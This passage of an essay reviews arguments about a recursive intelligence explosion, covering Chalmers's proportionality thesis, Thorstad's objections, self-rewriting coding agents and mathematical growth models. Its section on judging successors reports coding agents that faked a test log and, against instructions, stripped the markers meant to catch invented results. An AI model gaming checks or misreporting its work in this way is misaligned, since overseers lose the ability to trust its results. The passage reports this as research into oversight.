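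To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution might have needed extraordinary luck. Our existence doesn't rule this out, because anyone able to ask the question would live where that luck had occurred, however rare it was. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers accepted that such doubts made the evolutionary argument secondary.

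The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain simulation, since a more exact simulation would only match the original brain more closely. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. If AI first arrives by another method, Chalmers expects it to help people find an extendible one.

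The third premise repeats this step many times, and most of the dispute is about whether the repetition works.

### The proportionality thesis

The repetition rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also states it for any measurable ability G, such as programming, so that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. Write G(x) for the ability of system x, and G′(x) for the highest ability of any system that x could create. The argument needs two conditions:

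- People can create something better than themselves, so G′(people) > G(people).
- If one system has r times the ability of another, for any r above 1, the best system it could create is at least r times as able as the best the other could create.

Suppose people have an ability of 100 and can create a system with an ability of 110. That system is 1.1 times as able as people, so it can create a system with at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. The next can have at least 133.1. After n generations the ability is at least 100 × 1.1^n, which passes 100 times the human level by the 49th generation.

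Neither condition is enough alone. If people could create only a system with an ability of 90, proportionality would guarantee an ability of only 81 in the next generation and 72.9 in the one after. If people could create only their equal, it would guarantee only that each generation could do the same.

The thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, over the number of generations required. But an explosion in programming ability would matter much less if nothing else improved with it, so Chalmers adds the condition that a large enough rise in G must bring some rise in the abilities people care about, or at least in the ability to create systems that have them. He considers this more plausible for science than for happiness.

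### Four ways the chain could fail

Chalmers names three "structural obstacles" and a related worry about local maxima.

*Limits in intelligence space.* People might already be near the highest possible intelligence, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to a limit.

An intelligence explosion might fail to take off because people can't build anything that reaches the higher levels of intelligence, even if those levels exist. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a related objection from Walsh, who asks why the human level should be a special threshold. The argument doesn't strictly need it to be, because the threshold is wherever designers begin to produce better designers. Chalmers allows that a system well below human level could in principle pass it. The threshold could also be above human level, in which case a machine equal to one engineer would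 achieve nothing that a large team of engineers could not.

Each generation's gain in intelligence may be smaller than the last. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time, they would compound to no more than about 21%, however many generations followed. If the gains shrank more slowly, intelligence might have no ceiling and still not explode. For example, if the nth gain were 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence would eventually pass every finite level, but it would take about 600 generations to double and more than 10^19 to grow a hundredfold.

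A designer who makes only small improvements can get stuck at a local maximum, a design that every small change makes worse. Chalmers replies that designs can vary in so many ways that some path to a better design probably exists, and that a designer who sees a promising but very different design can go straight to it. This makes getting stuck permanently less likely, but it doesn't show that anyone could find the path with reasonable effort.

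The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which excludes such a series. The answer is correct, but one can then doubt that a next generation meeting this definition will exist. Chalmers conceded that proportionality was the key issue and was disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

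His own evidence for the thesis is brief. He says that Turing was only relatively slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. He adds that even if the thesis fails and no algorithm could be much better than the human one, machines could still be far faster and more numerous than humans. In his view, a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would come close to AI++.

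A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how much the argument depends on the thesis by replacing design with teaching. A superteacher surpasses every existing teacher. Teachers also train teachers, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity would limit the process anyway. Good's argument has the same form, so it needs evidence that designing machines differs from teaching people in these respects.

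### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is coherent and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, because rapid growth often stops. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from that period predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion.

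He expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it.

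But chips kept improving in those years, because companies increased their research effort enough to offset the fall in productivity. In a self-improvement loop, the improved systems supply the extra effort themselves. Falling productivity therefore slows the loop only if it outpaces the growth in effort, and Thorstad's examples don't establish which would change faster.

A second reason is that bottlenecks can remain when most of a process speeds up. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time become instantaneous and the rest take as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Mines, chip factories and power stations are likely bottlenecks. Thorstad also points to physical limits, such as the size of transistors, which are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

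His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The largest number of transistors on a chip went from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

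This last argument depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. A linear rise in a chess or Go rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, as in Ord's example. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure. He could fairly answer that the odds of winning a board game are not intelligence, but the rating he relies on is not intelligence either.

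Thorstad's objection to the Turing example is stronger. The example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. It also confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. Chalmers can avoid the confusion by using design ability as his G, but then, as Thorstad points out, he would have to explain how the computers Turing designed were good designers, and it is not obvious that they could design anything.

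Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the scenarios in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In one, researchers who had simulated one brain might quickly simplify the simulation or scan other brains. Thorstad finds this plausible, but says such examples show only that the first improvements to a new technology can be quick.

### Replies to Thorstad

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version would be nearly as worrying for AI safety, is supported by better arguments and is less vulnerable to the objections. They also defend strong growth, using data on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* is more cautious, calling the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could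 quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

The weak version escapes much of Thorstad's criticism because he argues against growth sustained over many orders of magnitude. A process that stalled after making machines ten times more capable would prove him right, but could still cause most of the harm people fear. His objections about bottlenecks and ideas getting harder to find also apply to shorter periods of growth, but less strongly, since he accepts that research may go "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

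One of the model's creators presented it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter criticized its assumption that doubling effective compute is equivalent to doubling the number of AI researchers. The commenter argued that human researchers bring different ideas and training, while copies of a system are all the same. The creator responded by asking readers to imagine unlimited copies of Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. The copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would be useful, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all her blind spots. Both effects are probably real, so the value of each extra copy depends on how different the copies can become.

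### Building an equal

Chalmers's first condition requires people to create something better than themselves, not just equal to them. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) had already made this distinction. If people can build a machine as intelligent as a human, that machine could build another at the same level, but it does not follow that either could improve itself without end. Hall calls a learner that can do so *universal*, and asks whether any such learner exists.

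The record of AI up to 2007 suggested that a system could not design a more intelligent successor. Researchers had built many learning programs in the hope of unlimited growth, but each had stalled at a disappointing level. The best known were Douglas Lenat's AM, which searched for interesting mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko, which could also change its own rules for searching. Both worked well at first but then stopped making progress. Some researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was a "bootstrap fallacy". Hall also reports a theoretical argument for this view, that fast learning requires strong assumptions about what there is to learn, which make a learner less general and more likely to get stuck.

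Hall nevertheless concluded that universality was possible, because the scientific community seems to have it. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow set in their ways and die, but the community replaces its assumptions when they fail, and nobody has found an upper bound on what it can learn. Copies of a machine with human-level intelligence could form such a community. He suspected that an average person falls just short of universality. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might begin runaway self-improvement.

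The example shows that a group can go on learning indefinitely. It gives less support to an explosion, because scientists in 2000 had much the same brains as scientists in 1700. Most of the difference came from better instruments, better methods and far larger numbers. Hall expected a slower take-off than others did because he thought it would need a whole community of research-level minds. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. But programming, one of the skills the loop requires, turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs in which AI systems became useful.

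### Improvement on fixed hardware

Hutter doubts that intelligence could explode in a simulated society with fixed computing power, where people could not build faster computers for themselves. They would still have inventions, fashions and new forms of politics, but he classes most of this as change, much like the change in the real world when people discover or run out of a natural resource.

Those who expect an explosion from software alone reply that the same hardware can do more thinking with better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues say that better algorithms have the same effect as a larger fleet of computers. If researchers halve the computation that an artificial researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, or the same number twice as fast, and these can look for the next improvement. Past progress has been fast. One recent estimate for modern models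 is that the computing power needed for a given performance falls about sixfold a year, rather than threefold.

However, that progress came as computing power also grew, by about fourfold a year for the largest training runs over the last decade. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, and some ideas show a benefit only in large models. Nobody knows how fast algorithms would have improved if the laboratories had kept the computers they had in 2015. An AI research force with fixed hardware would also have to split its computing power between thinking and running experiments.

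A finite machine has a best program, so improvement on fixed hardware must eventually stop. That limit alone doesn't make an explosion implausible in Hutter's finite sense. His claim depends on today's programs already being fairly close to the best ones for their hardware, but he gives no evidence that they are. There is also no evidence that improvement would continue at a similar pace without new chips, as the software-only view assumes.

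### What a program can learn from itself

Some researchers have tried to settle the question with theorems. Matt Mahoney, who proposed text compression as a test of intelligence, proved that the information in a program that repeatedly rewrites itself without input grows at most logarithmically with the number of rewrites (*A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*, 2008).

Each version of a self-improving system determines the next, so anyone who has the first version can reproduce the millionth by running the process for a million rounds. The only information they need beyond the first version is the number of rounds. Writing "one million" takes about 20 bits and "one billion" about 30, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. A billion rounds of self-improvement therefore add only slightly more than 30 bits to the system's Kolmogorov complexity.

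This is less of an obstacle to self-improvement than it sounds, because Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how long it takes to work something out. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a list of all the best moves contains hardly any more information than the rules, but it would still be very useful to a player.

AlphaZero shows how much capability can come from computation, since it became superhuman using only the rules and games against itself. Its network has millions of adjustable numbers, but someone with the original program, the rules and the same sequence of random numbers could reproduce them all. In Mahoney's terms, it therefore gained almost no information. AlphaZero did not redesign itself, because people wrote its learning method and that method stayed the same throughout training. It is therefore evidence about the theorem but not an example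 of an intelligence explosion.

Mahoney's limit matters more for facts about the world. A closed program can work out the consequences of what it already contains, but it could not calculate the melting point of a new alloy from the rules of chess. The limit therefore prevents a closed program from coming to know everything. It does not apply to a system that reads, measures and experiments, because such a system receives new information.

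### Improvement by proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, described in 2003, rewrites itself only if it can prove that the change is worthwhile. It starts with any problem-solving program and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its goal and what is known about its environment. Part of the machine searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would lead to more expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing the search. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

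Schmidhuber showed that every change a Gödel machine makes to its own code is optimal in the sense that the machine has proved the change better than leaving the code alone and continuing to look for a better rewrite. The result assumes that the axioms are true and consistent, and it doesn't establish how often the machine will find such a proof.

A Gödel machine might easily prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same answers as a slower one. A proof that a new neural network will do better science is much harder to imagine, because that depends on facts about the world that nobody can write down as axioms. Such a machine might never change itself, even when many improvements were available. Schmidhuber expected Gödel machines to lead to an intelligence explosion, but Chalmers was "given pause" by how far their implementation lagged behind the theory.

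Another difficulty arises when the successor also relies on proofs. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A machine therefore cannot prove from its axioms that everything a successor might derive from the same axioms is true. It can prove this about a successor with weaker axioms, but if each generation requires such a proof, the axioms must get weaker each time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff discussed this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) and looked for ways around it.

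Samuel Alexander proved a similar result about intelligence in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020). His idealised agents know only truths, have unlimited time for deduction and can name ordinals, which include the whole numbers and continue beyond them. He ranks an agent by how far up the ordinals it can go while still knowing that it is naming ordinals. Suppose a parent agent creates a child agent single-handedly, knows the child's program and knows that everything the child will ever claim is true. The parent then ranks above the child. For example, if the child can name every whole number and nothing higher, the parent can describe "the first ordinal after everything my child will ever name" and knows that this is an ordinal too.

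On this measure, a sole creator cannot produce a successor more intelligent than itself. In a line of sole creators, the rank falls with every generation, and the line must end because ordinals, unlike fractions, cannot decrease forever. Agents that collaborate can avoid this limit because none of them needs to understand the whole design.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the parent knows its child is truthful. The people who train a language model choose the training procedure, but they cannot predict the finished model's output, let alone know that all of it will be true. The ranking also leaves out speed and practical skill, so an engineer could rank above a chess program that beats her every time. The result applies to designers who fully understand and trust what they build, but recent AI has advanced by building systems that their designers do not fully understand.

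### Programs that rewrite their own code

Experimental systems test whether a new version is better instead of proving it. In *Self-Taught Optimizer* (2023), Eric Zelikman and colleagues wrote a short program that uses a language model to propose improved versions of other programs and keeps the best one, then ran it on its own code. With GPT-4 as the language model, the program became better at improving others, partly because it adopted known search methods such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it became worse. One would expect this difference if self-improvement takes off only above some threshold.

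The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, describes an experiment with coding agents, each made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. Each round of the experiment picks an agent from an archive, lets it propose and make a change to its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. The new agent joins the archive if it still works, even if it is not the best so far, because further changes to a mediocre agent sometimes produce an excellent one.

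After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. It had given itself better tools for editing files and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose between them. Agents improved less in versions of the experiment without the archive or without self-modification. Some of the changes also helped when the researchers put a different language model into the agent.

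The language model, the test problems, and the rules for choosing parents and running the archive did not change. The final score on SWE-bench was about level with the best open-source agents people had built at the time. This suggests that the experiment recovered much of what careful engineers could get out of the same kind of model, but it does not show that the system could do far better than they could.

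*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues, reports a similar rise, from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench problems. The agent's changes to its own code made little difference on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying model already reasoned well. Code around a model can help it use its abilities, but it helps less where the model already uses them well.

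Two successors from 2026 loosened different restrictions. *Group-Evolving Agents* lets several agents share their experience instead of improving in separate lines. It scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the problems, compared with 56.7% for earlier self-improving methods and 71.8% for the best system designed by people. On Polyglot it scored 88.3%, well above the comparable human design. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, allows the program to rewrite its procedure for proposing changes as well as the agent that does the tasks. The program added a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance, and these improvements also helped in areas other than those where it developed them. The tasks, the evaluation and most of the outer loop stayed fixed.

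These experiments show that systems can make useful improvements to their own code over many rounds. They don't yet test the complete chain that Chalmers describes, because the underlying model, which supplies most of the intelligence, stays frozen. To complete the chain, a system would have to design and train a better model, which takes far more resources than editing a program. AI can already do parts of that work. Genewein and colleagues list faster methods of matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training, among recent discoveries by AI.

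### Judging a successor

A designer also has to recognise improvements. AlphaZero could do this because the rules of the game determine who has won. People can judge chess engines the same way, without understanding their moves. Similarly, a simple program can verify a formal proof that no person could have found.

Most abilities have no such judge, so designers rely on samples of tasks, and repeatedly selecting the best scorers makes the results misleading. Suppose 80 agents all have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts 200 problems. The best will typically score about 59% by luck alone, and a designer who keeps that agent will wrongly believe it is an improvement. Testing it on new problems would reveal the mistake, but detecting small gains takes many problems. Distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 51% with reasonable confidence takes about 20,000 independent problems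 for each agent.

Agents can also raise their scores without getting better. In one test with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent wrote a fake log showing that it had run its software tests and passed. The researchers then rewarded agents for not inventing such results. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect invented results, although the researchers had told it not to. They found out because they could read the code. If a successor's work were too complicated for anyone to follow, people could mistake the same kind of cheating for progress.

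Once systems exceed human level, people may be unable to tell which of two answers is better. Two systems might propose different research programmes, only one of which would work, and experts might find no fault in the arguments for either. One suggested solution is to have AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But these judges would have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them. Debate may work less well when the judge could not understand the evidence.

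If each system judges its own successor instead, a blind spot can pass from one generation to the next. A system that mistakes confident answers for correct ones will prefer a more confident successor, which may then do the same. Real-world tests can correct this because their results don't depend on what the designer believes, but they take time. A drug trial can last for years even if designing the drug took an afternoon. To save time, a designer could concentrate on tasks that can be checked quickly and reliably, such as code and formal mathematics. It would then know much more about how well its successor proves theorems than about how well the successor judges which theorems are worth proving.

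## When repeated improvement becomes explosive

How fast a chain of successors raises ability depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long each round takes. Good specified neither. Later researchers put both into equations, and fairly small differences between these equations determine whether growth slows down, stays exponential or reaches infinity by a fixed date.

### Doublings that speed up

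Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Artificial researchers then take over, running on the computers they improve. Their first doubling also takes two years. Afterward they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

| Doublings completed | Year | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
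| 3 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 1,024 |

Each doubling uses up half of the time left before year 4, so speed passes every finite value by then. This is singular growth.

The schedule is Ord's simplified version of an older model. Solomonoff (1985) assumed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would fall proportionally faster as artificial researchers, bought at a fixed rate of spending, joined the human ones. If a year's spending at the initial price could buy as much research capacity as the whole human community had, the model reached infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

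Solomonoff based his own forecast on the 11-year case. He guessed that 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million by 2025, and he imagined people spending $10 million a year on them. He didn't expect an infinite result. Infinities in science, he wrote, usually mean that the equations no longer hold. These equations depended on the cost of computing continuing to fall exponentially, which until then had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the research community could grow a hundredfold in those 11 years.

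### The growth equation

Recent models often start from a more general equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how the rate changes as A grows. When A doubles, the rate doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. When r is 1, all doublings take equally long, which is exponential growth. When r is 2, each takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's schedule. When r is 1.5, each takes about 71% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings still take a finite total time. When r is 0.5, each takes about 1.41 times as long as the last.

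The table gives the time A takes to reach various levels if k is 1 and A starts at 1. The number e is about 2.718.

| r | A at time t | Reaches 10 | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches 1,000,000 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 | never |
| 1 | e^t | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 1.37 | 1.94 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

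Growth is singular if and only if r is above 1. So under this equation, any growth that stays faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time.

### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent can be derived from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity.

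The exponent λ (lambda) represents duplication of effort. It is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.

The exponent β (beta) is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology has become four times as advanced, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth they did before. With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown too.

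To apply this to AI, let A be the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power, and suppose that they can already do research as well as people. If C is the computing power available, the amount of artificial research labour is L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power stays constant, so does δ × C^λ, and the result is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, r is 1.3. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.7, r is 0.7, and growth is slower than exponential.

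In this version A measures efficiency, so the artificial researchers become faster or more numerous but no better at thinking. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and in Hutter's terms it is closer to a speed explosion than to an intelligence explosion. Ord regards the model as something like a lower bound, since the artificial researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the equation could overestimate growth, because it puts all the computing power into research labour and has no separate term for the experiments the researchers need to run.

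### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In an August 2026 paper, Ord shows that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without ever reaching a singularity. His example replaces A^r with A × log A, where log A is the natural logarithm of A.

Suppose A starts at 2. (It has to start above 1 to grow, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.) After one, two, three and four units of time, A is about 6.6, 168, 1.1 million and 27 million billion. A soon overtakes any exponential, but it is still finite at every date, because log A grows exponentially and an exponential is always finite.

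The doubling times still shrink towards zero, but more slowly than in Solomonoff's schedule, roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... These fractions have no finite total, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take infinitely long, whereas in Solomonoff's schedule they fit into four years.

Ord thinks such an equation is plausible if a larger research community makes each member slightly more productive. If each of A artificial researchers contributes in proportion to log A, their combined progress is proportional to A × log A. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist best known for predicting a technological singularity, preferred this equation in 2003 because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord admits that growth would have to fall within a narrow range to follow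 this equation. A little duplication of effort, or ideas that got slightly harder to find, could easily push growth out of that range.

### Rounds that take time

The range becomes much wider when improvement takes time to feed back into research. In the equations so far, every improvement speeds up research immediately. This is a good approximation for some feedback loops. If a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. But training a new AI model can take months, and the model can't speed up research until it is ready.

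Suppose instead that improvement happens in rounds of one year, and that each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the first five rounds, and after ten it has 209 digits. Each round adds a finite amount, and only finitely many rounds end before any given date, so A can't reach infinity however steeply the gains increase. If improvement is continuous and follows dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one year, when the version with rounds has only reached 2.

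Singular growth therefore requires the rounds to get shorter. Ord proves that it happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, as in the example of one-year rounds. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below some limit even after infinitely many rounds. If the total time is finite and the gains have an infinite total, all the rounds end before some date, and by then A has passed every finite value.

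Solomonoff's schedule meets both conditions, and would still meet them if each round added only 1 to the speed, as long as the rounds kept halving in length. The rounds can also shorten more slowly than that. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much faster each generation of machines must be to produce a singularity. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the original, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so there is a singularity.

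However large the gains, A can't reach infinity in a finite time if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes, say, 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, after just over two years, a number with 620 digits, but it never reaches infinity. In a contrasting example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. After four rounds, which again take about two years, A has risen by only about 2. Growth over those two years would be far less noticeable than in the first example, yet A reaches infinity before year 101.

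Real laboratories update their models, tools and chips on overlapping schedules, so progress is smoother than it would be in separate rounds. Ord reaches the same conclusion when A grows continuously at a rate that depends on its value a fixed time earlier. If that delay is six months, growth over the next six months depends only on values A has already had. Those values are finite, so A is still finite at the end of the six months, and the same reasoning applies to each six-month period after that.

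### A floor on the length of a round

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, growth can't be singular, but it can still be very fast. Suppose the artificial researchers in Solomonoff's schedule need at least an eighth of a year, or about six and a half weeks, for each doubling. They reach this minimum with their fifth doubling.

| Year | Speed if rounds keep halving | Speed if rounds stop at 1/8 year |
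|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.875 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 |
| 5 | | 16,384 |
| 6 | | 4,194,304 |

From then on, speed doubles eight times a year, which is a factor of 2^8 = 256. This is ordinary exponential growth, but each year brings as much improvement as 16 years did at the human pace.

Actual generation times range from seconds to decades. Ord estimates that a successor to EUV lithography, the method used to print the smallest features on chips, would take decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the code that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold would probably run out of useful changes if its model stayed the same, as the model did in the experiments with self-rewriting coding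 agents. Ord expects AI to shorten many of these loops considerably, but thinks it highly unlikely that the time any of them takes could get arbitrarily close to zero.

Ord's paper seems to have drawn no published reply by early October 2026, but a separate model from September, in Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), also treats the length of the development cycle as a limit on growth. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, as the boost that a small improvement in AI gives to later research divided by how much harder the remaining research gets. Only help that survives testing and reaches the next system counts toward the boost. If an improvement makes research 6% more productive through better AI assistance but 4% less productive because the next problems are harder, the reproduction number is 1.5.

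The effect of a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. More money or researchers make everything happen sooner, but in the basic version of the model they don't change the reproduction number. They also can't speed up this growth indefinitely. At a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect can grow by at most 50% per cycle, so if a cycle takes six months, it can't grow by more than 125% a year, however much research effort is added.

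### Ceilings and phases

Even if each round must take some minimum time, speed in Solomonoff's schedule still rises forever, which no physical machine could match. A real machine would eventually reach one of the limits Ord lists, such as the best possible chip of its kind.

A limit on ability has a different effect from a limit on how fast ability can rise. If A can gain only so much per year, its graph becomes a sloping straight line. If its percentage growth has a maximum, as with the eight doublings a year, the graph becomes an exponential. Only a ceiling on A itself makes the graph level off. The standard equation for this is

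dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K),

where K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, its percentage growth is 99% of what it would be without a ceiling. At half of K, it is 50%, and at K it is zero. Ord mentions two ways this slowdown could come about. A system might be approaching the best possible design, or it might be getting too large and complicated to improve. In the latter case, it could stop far short of the best design.

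Putting the two kinds of limit together, Ord considers this sequence plausible:

1. People do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate itself rises. Growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Fully automated research continues at a steady, much faster exponential rate.
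4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a stop.

The sequence depends on each round improving ability by about the same percentage. If that percentage shrank from round to round, the third phase would be slower than exponential, and if it grew, the phase could be faster.

Most of the rise might come after growth stops accelerating. In the example with a minimum round of an eighth of a year, suppose the ceiling is about a million times the original speed, or 20 doublings. The accelerating phase takes almost four years and makes the computers 32 times as fast. The steady exponential phase then multiplies their speed by about 33,000 in less than two years, if they don't slow down before the ceiling.

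Burtsev also simulated growth towards a ceiling, with problems that get harder as systems approach it. He set "AGI" halfway to the ceiling and "ASI" four-fifths of the way, measured by research capability, and assumed that improvements take six months to feed back into research. Without any feedback from AI, his model reaches AGI in 24 years, a figure he chose to match a survey of experts.

| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
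|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Weak (reproduction number always below 1) | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Moderate (slightly above 1 for a while) | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even weak feedback, which never amplifies itself, brings ASI forward by about 22 years. With very strong feedback, the step from AGI to ASI takes less than six months. In every case the reproduction number falls below 1 near the ceiling, although Burtsev points out that a scientific breakthrough could raise the ceiling and start another burst. The dates are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback directly, so he chose values that produce different kinds of growth, and he gives no evidence that AGI and ASI lie at the points he assigns them on the scale.

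### What past growth can reveal

Observations from a limited period can't show whether growth is singular, because that depends on what happens at every later level of ability. Two processes could both follow dA/dt = A² from 1 up to 1,000, which takes 0.999 units of time, and no measurement during that period could distinguish them. If one continues in the same way, it reaches infinity 0.001 units later. If the other keeps the proportional growth rate it had at 1,000, it grows exponentially and has reached only about 2,700 by then.

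The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the percentage growth rate of world population had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years, which corresponds to an r of 2. Population growth has since slowed, so even a pattern that had held for that long was a poor guide to what came next. Slow growth may not last either, because a loop with an r below 1 today could speed up after a new discovery.

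Measurements are also too rough to settle cases near the borderline. If k is 1 and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity at time 100 when r is 1.01, but never does when r is 0.99. At time 10, A is about 37,600 with the higher r and 13,800 with the lower. Both have grown more than ten-thousandfold, yet they differ by less than a factor of three, and most measures of AI ability are not precise enough to show which curve fits better.

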